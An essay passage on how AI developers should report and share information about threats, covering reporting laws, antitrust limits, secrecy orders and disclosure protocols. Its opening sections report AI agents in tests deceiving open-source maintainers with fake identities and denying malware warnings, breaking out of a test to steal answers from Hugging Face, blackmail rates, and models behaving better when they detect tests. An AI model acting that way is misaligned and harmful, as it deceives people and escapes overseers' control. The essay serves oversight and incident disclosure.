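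The more serious case began in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

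In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. According to AISI's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then pressed the project's two maintainers by emailing them as invented people and endorsing the code from a second account, with the endorsement timed to look independent. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

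This was pressure and deception but not extortion, because the agent did not threaten the maintainers with harm. The distinction affects what other targets need to know. Deception fails once someone exposes the false identities, but a target who knows who the extortionist is still faces the threat and has to decide whether to give in.

AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the problem and worked with it to notify the users Mythos 5 had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and published its account a week after discovering the problem. As the outside tester, it knew more about the incident than Anthropic, which had made the model, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quoted Anthropic as looking forward to learning more from AISI.

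### The October investigations

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the behavior revealed about the model. When the company restarted the exercise from a point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). Three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Mythos 5 often continued even when told that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, the Associated Press reported in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

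*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test, for AISI, the possible excuse that the model thought the maintainers were fictional. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. During the original incident, its reasoning included "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. The paper found similar problems in other companies' models.

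Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, that behavior won't protect future targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, down from roughly 80%.

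### The developer's conflict of interest

An AI agent, unlike a ransom gang, usually leaves a transcript of what it read and wrote, which the developer often holds and can search. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes three break-ins by Claude models that the company found in its own records, and urges other developers to search theirs. A later search by Anthropic, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found four incidents, including those three, and nothing else as severe. None of the four was coercion, but the same method could find threats.

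The developer also has a strong reason to keep quiet if it finds that its model has threatened somebody, because it may be to blame rather than the victim. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to the Associated Press, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had been slow to reveal another breach.

A developer may also have reasons to publicize an incident. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were. Obsolete complained more mildly that OpenAI's account of its first incident seemed intended as much to promote its models' abilities as to inform the public. The public may therefore hear about impressive hacks but not about an assistant that threatened a customer over a refund. An outsider who can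 read the records would help with both problems, and AISI planned such a review of its own incident with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. By contrast, eWeek reported that Anthropic kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release testing. Whatever the reason, that left one fewer outside body with its own pre-release records of the model's behavior.

Sometimes the developer has no useful records either. When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they do with it. With agents like the one that attacked Shambaugh, the operator may be the only person who knows what instructions the agent was given. A reporting system that relied only on developers would miss these cases.

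### Unrecognized senders and many copies

Someone may not know that an AI is pressuring them. The maintainers in the AISI incident saw what looked like several people who agreed with one another, but one AI agent was behind all of them. If the maintainers had known this, they would have had no reason to give the apparent agreement any weight.

Knowing that a threat comes from an AI also changes whom the target should call. The prospect of prison does not deter an AI, but whoever runs it can turn it off, which nobody can do to a ransom gang. AISI, for example, ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. However, a person might pose as an AI to avoid blame, so neither the target nor the developer should assume that a threat came from an AI just because it claims to.

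Copies of one model can approach many people at once. Because they have the same training, they will tend to try similar things in similar situations, even without a plan like that of the fictional Agent-4, which wrote to dozens of governments. They can also build on one another's work. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

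Unlike a report about one criminal, a report about one copy of an AI model is informative about all the others. But the information goes out of date quickly. Anyone who relied on Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate would badly misjudge later Claude models, so reports should name the exact version. Similar messages to two targets are only weak evidence of a common source, since two unrelated people could be using the same model.

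### Published reports as training data

Models learn from internet text, so publishing reports about AI systems that threaten people might make later models more likely to do the same. Anthropic's explanation for the 2025 blackmail somewhat supports this worry. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's belief that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The Next Web (2026) suggested that the test resembled familiar stories about cornered AIs and the model continued the story, which it described as perhaps the simplest possible explanation.

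Kutasov and colleagues more cautiously write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. A model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, and its developer then trains it to be a helpful assistant. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model had to act alone, it seems to have relied on what it had learned from the earlier text.

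The researchers offer three main pieces of evidence. A small-scale version of the later training slightly reduced the misbehavior, so the later training probably did not cause it. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was playing a character its safety training had not covered. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

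The last result shows that stories about well-behaved AIs can help, but not that stories about hostile AIs caused the problem. The model could also have learned blackmail from novels, news and court records about people. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with stories about hostile AIs and one without. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming other people's writing, although its researchers admit to gaps in their own safety training.

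Incident reports may do little harm even if Anthropic is right about science fiction. The models in these experiments had finished learning from internet text before the 2025 blackmail study came out, so that study cannot have caused their behavior. A single report also adds little text. AISI's 35-page technical report might contain 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than 0.2% of the 14 million used in an early version of the story training. Thousands of news articles about the same incident would add more.

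A greater risk may be that models learn to recognize a published test. A model trained on accounts of the executive's affair may behave well because it recognizes the scenario, which would make the test weak evidence of how it would treat a real executive. Lynch and colleagues put their transcripts online, which lets others check their conclusions but also makes the transcripts available as training data for later models.

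None of this justifies keeping incidents secret. Developers can publish what happened and how it ended, give the full transcripts only to researchers who need them, and keep both the published accounts and the transcripts out of their own training data. They can't make competitors exclude them too, but they can label the files to make that easy.

### What to tell the target, rivals and the government

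A developer should tell the person targeted that the sender was an AI, which names and accounts it used, what it was trying to get, and whether it is still running. The developer should do this even if the attempt failed, because another copy of the AI might try again under a different name, and should not ask for silence in return. If the AI had read private information, the developer should say what it was and whether the transcript shows the AI sending it to anyone. The transcript gives the person a rare advantage over victims of human blackmail, who have only the blackmailer's word that no copies exist.

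Rivals need to know the model's version, the tools and instructions it had, the kind of pressure it used, how often this happened in repeated runs, and what stopped it, but they don't need the person's name or secret. The summer's break-ins show why such details are useful. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on July 30, and within a week OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones from tests by the same outside company, Irregular. According to the Associated Press, an Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same problem that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's report may not have prompted the other two, but any developer that used Irregular could learn from it where to look.

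The government needs enough information to check the developer's account of an incident, including the relevant transcripts and the number of runs without incident. It also needs any sign that a person told the AI to make the threat, since the police would then have a suspect. The developer should say whether the AI threatened, deceived or merely pestered its target, and should mark its explanation of the behavior as provisional. AISI and Anthropic, for example, studied the same incident for almost three months and still disagreed about why newer models behaved better.

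## What the law requires to be reported and allows to be shared

A developer that receives a threat can usually keep it secret without breaking any law. Most reporting duties begin only after an event such as a death, a serious data breach or a ransom payment, so a company that refuses a demand or quietly gives in to it may never have to report it. The law also lets companies tell one another about most threats, but it only partly protects those that do. A government that is pressuring a company can sometimes forbid it to tell anyone.

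### Three state laws on AI incidents

Three American states have passed nearly identical reporting laws for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. So do the reporting duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

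1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

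The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model doing, without meaningful human oversight, what would be extortion if a person did it. But the risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI that extorted $500,000 from each of 1,000 companies would reach only half the dollar threshold, even if all the payments counted as one incident. Extortion directed by a person, like the campaign in which a criminal used Claude Code against 17 organizations, probably doesn't fit this part of the definition.

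The first category leaves a larger gap. If a gang stole a frontier model's weights and threatened to publish them unless the developer paid, the theft would not meet that definition until someone was hurt, even though this may be the most dangerous extortion attempt a developer could face.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to tell its Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, and the report goes to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but developers must tell both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not necessarily cover a bomb threat.

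The reports can be very short. They give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description, but need not include a coercer's exact words, deadline or email address. Officials may pass them to other parts of government, and all three laws exempt the reports from public records requests. Other developers are guaranteed only anonymized annual summaries. These begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, and a coercer could approach every company in the industry before they appear.

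### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these definitions to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. Nobody made a threat, so this was not coercion, but the definitions can be applied to threats in the same way.

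The first three categories did not apply because they require actual harm of a kind that the breach had not caused. That left the fourth, which has three conditions:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide this.
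- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition was arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it was a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition.

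They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Their main complaint is that a company can't tell whether it must report until it knows whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, which is what reporting is meant to find out. The company also makes this judgment about itself. A cautious company might report anyway to avoid a penalty of up to $1 million, but one that wanted to stay silent would have a reasonable argument that it could.

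After OpenAI voluntarily published an account of the breach, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote on August 3 that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records of the breach and of any earlier intrusion by its models. State officials can therefore investigate an incident that no AI law requires a company to report, but only if they learn about it. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

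One proposal would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose security failures. Companies could send a simple notice first and the details later. The requirement would probably cover an AI agent that blackmailed a customer. It would not cover a foreign official who threatened an engineer, because nothing would have happened to the model or the company's computers.

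### Duties under other laws

The European Union's AI Act defines reportable events more broadly. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for harm to rights or property. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt.

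In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the duties are not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that the rule was still under review on November 11. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, most companies can choose whether to report.

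The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably include the large AI developers. Covered organizations would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes that the payment rule would apply even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report. This would help fill the gap in payment records, but a company that refused to pay after a minor attack would not have to report anything. A company that weakened a safeguard instead of paying would not have to report either, because CIRCIA defines a ransom payment as money or other property.

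Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 also requires companies to report payments to cyber extortionists, but not demands that they refuse. Since May 2025, companies that do business in Australia and have annual turnover above A$3 million have had 72 hours to report a payment. The Act covers any "payment or benefit", so it might apply to a developer that gave a gang access to a model.

The UK government announced plans in July 2025 that would go further. They would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require other victims to tell the government before paying. They would also require a first report of a ransomware attack within 72 hours. Notice before payment is better than notice afterward, because officials could tell the victim whether the gang had broken its promises to others. But the victim would have to spend part of the time before the gang's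 deadline waiting for an answer, which would increase the pressure to pay.

Publicly traded companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists this duty among those that will continue alongside CIRCIA. The US attorney general can delay disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Because the filing is public, it may help a coercer judge how much the target has to lose.

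Coercers can use reporting duties as threats. In November 2023, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack. The four-day rule had not yet taken effect, so the complaint was mostly a way to embarrass the company. Today a gang could threaten to report a victim that had missed the deadline.

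| Law | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
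| EU AI Act | Serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the code | In force |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours | Final rule under review |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Payment to a cyber extortionist | Australian Signals Directorate | 72 hours | In force |
| UK ransomware plans | Attack; intention to pay | Government | 72 hours for an attack | Announced July 2025 |
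| US securities rules | Material cyber incident | Investors, through the SEC | Four business days | In force |

### Three threats

Suppose a gang steals a private American developer's code and demands $1 million, much as TeamPCP did with Mistral's repositories. The thieves have not taken model weights or personal data, and the developer refuses to pay. Today the developer would probably not have to report the theft to anyone. The state laws don't apply because nobody has been hurt. The EU duty probably doesn't apply either, unless the theft seriously harms the company's property or involves its model. The developer has nothing to report in Australia because it has paid nothing, and it has no public shareholders to inform.

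Small changes to these facts could create several duties. If the code included European customers' names and passwords, EU privacy law would normally give the developer 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. If the developer did business in Australia and paid the gang, it would have to report the payment. Once CIRCIA takes effect, the theft might be substantial enough to report. None of these duties would require the developer to warn other companies the gang might target.

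In the second case, a foreign official privately tells an engineer that the engineer's relatives abroad will lose their jobs unless the engineer hands over research. None of the eight laws in the table covers this, because the official has not broken into a computer, received a payment or used an AI model. If the engineer gives in, a law may eventually require the theft to be reported, but by then it will be too late to prevent it.

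One useful exception is that US rules require people with security clearances to report attempts to obtain classified information through blackmail or coercion, even if the attempts fail. An engineer without a clearance, who may know just as much about a frontier model, has no such duty. Developers could put a similar rule in their employment contracts, provided they protect employees who report such attempts.

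Finally, suppose an AI agent threatens to publish someone's medical records unless they withdraw a complaint about its operator. This is plainly blackmail, but the harm falls far below the state laws' threshold. The category for deceptive models does not apply either, because the agent threatened a member of the public and did not deceive its developer. The EU law is the most likely to apply. If the agent had breached rules that protect privacy as a fundamental right, the developer would have 15 days to report under the code. Elsewhere, the developer may be free to choose whether to report the incident.

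### Protection for sharing cyber threats

Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has given some legal protection to American companies that voluntarily share defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", such as the methods, addresses and malicious code that attackers use. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that companies sharing this information are exempt from antitrust liability and keep legal privilege and trade secret protection, and that public records requests cannot reveal what they told the government.

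A gang's hacking methods and a description of the stolen files would normally qualify. The ransom amount is less certain to qualify, though a company could argue that it helps describe the attack. A foreign official's spoken threat to an engineer would not qualify unless it was linked to a cyberattack. This law covers the first of the three threats much better than the other two.

The protection also keeps expiring. The law lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress renewed it on November 12. It lapsed again after January 30, 2026. The next renewal, on February 3, applied retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but a company that received a threat on February 1 could not have known that it would. A further extension runs only until December 11, 2026.

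Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a longer renewal of the cyber information sharing law. He wants changes to address free speech concerns. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House had passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not agreed to it. In early December, Congress was negotiating a temporary funding bill that would run into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That bill could include another short extension of the law.

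It is unclear how much the lapses matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the first lapse seemed to have had limited effect on sharing. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group skeptical of the law, points out that participation in the government's automated sharing program has fallen 65% since 2020. By 2024, only 87 participants from outside the federal government remained, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the program's public collection.

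These figures are good evidence that legal protection does not make people use a poor service, but weaker evidence that the protection is unnecessary, since they exclude emails and calls between companies' security teams. A six-week lapse is also a poor test, because companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law soon. If the law expired for good, their lawyers might become more cautious.

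### What rivals may tell each other

Competitors are generally free to exchange facts about an attack. The Internet Governance Project notes that US antitrust agencies have long distinguished technical security information from competitively sensitive information, such as prices and output. A developer can tell its rivals which email address a gang used and how the gang got into the system. The antitrust risk grows when developers discuss what they will sell, when they will release it or which customers they will refuse.

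The 2015 law makes the same distinction. It permits companies to exchange cyber threat indicators but doesn't protect boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning." This is awkward for companies facing a splitting attempt, because their rivals' plans are often the most useful thing to know. A company that tells a rival a customer has asked it to remove a safeguard is reporting a past event, but if it also offers to turn down the contract provided the rival does the same, the result might be an illegal agreement.

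In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., had taken part in an illegal boycott when they refused court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The Court ruled against them even though they argued that better pay would help poor defendants. Developers that jointly refused military contracts until the Pentagon dropped its "any lawful use" clause would face a serious risk of a similar ruling. They could argue that they wanted safer products, not higher prices, but few companies would want to test that argument in court.

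Antitrust law allows rivals to lobby the government together, so they could jointly ask Congress or the Pentagon to change the clause. Each could also decide on its own to refuse it. An agreement not to pay criminals is probably less risky than a boycott of a customer, since it doesn't restrict competition in any legitimate market. Using an intermediary doesn't remove the risk, because companies can make an illegal agreement through one. A lawyer would need to approve the sealed pledges that could help three developers refuse together before the developers used them.

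Public statements can also lead to lawsuits. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

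The suit does not involve coercion, and similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. But companies also use public statements to create common knowledge that they will resist a threat. Even a weak suit is expensive to defend, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance would be enough for most sharing about threats if regulators stated clearly that developers may compare the demands they have received. Developers could not safely rely on it to jointly refuse to deal with a customer.

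### Personal information

Privacy law is a smaller obstacle if companies share only what others need. Under the 2015 law, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In Europe, companies can often share personal data on the basis of their legitimate interest in security, but they must weigh that interest against those of the people concerned. This test would usually allow a company to share a gang's email address, but almost certainly not the details of an employee's affair. EU law also gives special protection to information about people's sex lives.

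Privacy laws strengthen the case for being slower to share suspects' names with rival developers than with the police. In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what many online services may reveal about the contents of users' messages. It has an exception for telling the government about an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, but no matching exception for telling a competitor. It is debatable whether the Act applies to chatbots. EU law also restricts private databases of criminal offenses.

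### Meetings with officials

Companies also lost some protection when meeting with the government as a group. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and companies meet without following the federal law on open meetings. The exemption mainly kept discussions and documents private, though people often described it as liability protection. Without it, a company might hesitate to describe an extortion attempt in front of officials and competitors.

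The government has since created a structure called ANCHOR-CI to improve sharing with industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). Before describing a threat at one of its meetings, a company should ask in writing whether the meeting is exempt from the open-meetings law and who may see the notes. While the 2015 law remains in force, it protects cyber threat indicators shared with the government, but not everything people say at a meeting.

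### Secrecy orders

A secrecy order forbids a company from revealing that a government has made a legal demand. In the United States, the FBI can demand some customer records through a national security letter without first asking a judge. It can also forbid the recipient from disclosing the letter if disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation or someone's life. The recipient can consult a lawyer and challenge the order in court. Companies may publish the number of letters they receive only in wide bands, such as 0 to 499.

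British law can bar a company from disclosing government demands that affect its product's design. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can order a company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, and the company may not reveal the order without permission. In February 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from the UK but did not confirm the order. Google told a US senator's office that it could not disclose such an order if it had received one.

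With an order of this kind, a state could press several developers without letting them compare its demands. Officials could tell each company that the others had already complied, and none of them could legally check whether this was true. Such an order is not automatically improper coercion, since a government may have a lawful reason for it.

The case for secrecy is strong when an order concerns a particular suspect. If a developer announced that the FBI had asked for someone's chats, the suspect could destroy evidence or flee. Secrecy can also protect an informant's life. It may protect the developer as well, because other governments that learn of a new way to extract data may demand to use it too.

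Secrecy is harder to justify when a government wants to change a product that millions of people use. There is no single suspect whom disclosure would tip off, and the public has a good reason to know that a product has become less secure. Governments reply that criminals would switch to another product if they knew about the change. That is a reasonable argument for hiding technical details, but not for hiding the existence of every order. In April 2025, the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance powers rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic details of Apple's case secret.

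Secrecy can also last much longer than necessary. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small American internet company, received a national security letter in 2004 and could not fully describe it until 2015. Congress has since required the FBI to review nondisclosure orders periodically. This is an improvement, but the first review may not come for three years, which is a long time in an industry where a model can become obsolete in months.

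Without a secrecy order, an official cannot compel a developer to keep a threat quiet, though different rules apply to classified information and confidentiality clauses. Anthropic, for example, could respond publicly when Hegseth gave it a deadline in February 2026. Contracts can also affect reporting duties, since California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Developers should look for such conflicts before they sign, because it may be too late to object once the government has made a demand.

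Courts could reduce the danger of splitting without making investigations public. A judge who approves a secrecy order could ask whether other companies have received similar demands and what officials have told them. A lawyer with a security clearance could compare the orders and alert the judge to any false claims. The companies still could not talk to one another, but the government could no longer assume that nobody would notice if it told them different stories.

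## Who is told first and how soon

Reporting laws set deadlines for telling particular offices, but a threatened company must decide who else should hear, and in what order. It can't take a warning back, and every recipient adds to the risk of a leak. It should therefore start with the people who need to act soonest, and share less detail with each larger group.

### Six audiences

| Audience | What it can do | What it could leak |
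|---|---|---|
| People in immediate danger | Leave home, change passwords, warn relatives | That the target is taking the threat seriously |
| Police or a security agency | Trace the sender, protect people, connect the case with others | The target's name and secrets, through court filings or other agencies |
| Other likely targets | Look for the same demand, check what the coercer said about them | The target's weaknesses and its probable answer |
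| All developers | Block the sender, close the route it used, prepare staff | The existence of the threat, probably to the press |
| Allied governments | Warn their own companies, act against a coercer on their territory | How investigators know what they know |
| The public | Protect their own accounts, recognize the sender | Everything in the warning, including to the coercer |

The people in immediate danger may not work for the company. If a gang has stolen users' conversations with a chatbot, a user whose conversation reveals a hiding place may be at more risk than the chief executive. That user needs to know what the gang has, but not what it demanded.

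Other likely targets are the companies that the coercer has named, or that share the product or supplier it is attacking. They should often hear at the same time as the police, because only they can say whether the coercer's claims about them are true. Allied governments usually hear later. They can arrest people the target's own police can't reach, but they may also have AI companies that would like to know a foreign competitor's weaknesses.

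### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams already have a simple way to mark how far a message may travel. A British government body created the Traffic Light Protocol in 1999, according to SecurityWeek, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. The current standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* explains who may receive each:

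- **TLP:RED:** only the people taking part in the exchange.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** only the recipients' own organizations.
- **TLP:AMBER:** the recipients' organizations and their clients.
- **TLP:GREEN:** the wider community, such as security teams across an industry.
- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone.

Recipients need explicit permission from a message's source to share it more widely. The Australian government labelled the Department of Home Affairs' report *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident* "clear", which means anyone may pass it on. The report covers a breach that exposed the contact and health data of about 12.9 million people.

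A single threat may need several messages with different labels. The name of a threatened employee should be labeled red. The demand and deadline could go to other likely targets as amber+strict, the sender's address to the whole industry as green, and advice for users to everyone as clear. Ordinary amber is a poor choice between AI companies, because their clients may be one another's rivals. If one developer had sent an amber message to Mercor, the data supplier that Lapsus$ extorted, Mercor could have passed it to several other developers.

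The labels depend on trust. They do not override a court order or a legal duty to report. A recipient can also give away a message labeled red without repeating it, for example by suddenly resetting every employee's password. The labels set no time limit on secrecy.

### Speed and delay

The best reason to share a warning quickly is that the coercer may already be writing to others. A warning can change a rival's answer if it arrives before the rival responds, but a day later it may be useless. Deadlines favor the coercer, who chose the date and may have had weeks to prepare. If a company spends 48 hours of a 72-hour deadline checking a threat, its rivals get at most 24 hours' notice.

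Companies also have good reasons to wait, starting with the need to check that the threat is real. A hoax wastes everyone's time, and a false report that a rival has given in would help the coercer. But a short warning needs little checking. Suppose a warning costs each recipient $20,000 in staff time and saves it $1 million if the threat is real. The warning is worthwhile if the threat has more than a 2% chance of being real. In practice the threshold should be higher, because companies would soon stop reading warnings if 49 out of 50 were false. The sender should also state what it has not yet checked.

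An active investigation can justify more delay. Police may be watching an account that the coercer still thinks is safe, and a notice to 50 companies could lead the coercer to abandon it. But the police can wait longer than the coercer's other targets can. The Australian investigation into TeamPCP began about four months before the arrests. A company should ask the police what harm a warning would do and tell them when it plans to send one.

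A company that is negotiating may have promised the coercer silence, which is a reason to limit what it says. It may also not want rivals to know that it is willing to pay, but keeping that secret mostly helps the company and harms its rivals.

Delay is easiest to defend when someone will get hurt if the coercer learns that the target has talked. After the Taliban kidnapped David Rohde, a New York Times reporter, in November 2008, the paper persuaded other news organizations not to report the kidnapping until he escaped seven months later. To keep the public from finding out, the paper had to tell many editors. Even in a case like this, a company can tell the few people who could help or who might otherwise reveal the threat by accident.

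Speed matters mainly for getting a few facts to a few recipients, and most of the reasons for delay don't apply to that because they concern details and large audiences. A company can usually tell other likely targets the deadline and the address the threat came from within hours, and hold back the rest.

### Embargoes

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately and waits, often for about 90 days, before publishing, so that the maker has time to fix the flaw before most attackers hear of it. OpenAI used private disclosure last summer, after its agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program, on their way to breaking into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's account of the attack described the program only in general terms.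 OpenAI named Artifactory the next day. It had told JFrog about the flaw, which JFrog confirmed it had fixed.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar sequence for dangerous abilities in AI models. Whoever discovers such an ability would tell a coordinator in the US government, who would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare, before the public hears. They warn that vague definitions could lead companies that fear liability to report too much and overwhelm the coordinator. The sequence suits threats quite well, with the defenders including other likely targets.

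The waiting period for disclosing software flaws is harder to copy. Once users have installed a patch, the flaw is of little use to attackers and secrecy is no longer needed. A threat often can't be ended this way. A company can fix the flaw that let a gang steal its files, but the gang still has the files, so there is no obvious point at which it becomes safe to talk about the threat.

An embargo on a security flaw keeps attackers from learning about it, but a coercer already knows about its own threat. Keeping the threat secret can hide from the coercer only what the target has found out, whom it has told and what it plans to do. The coercer can also end the secrecy at any time by making the threat public.

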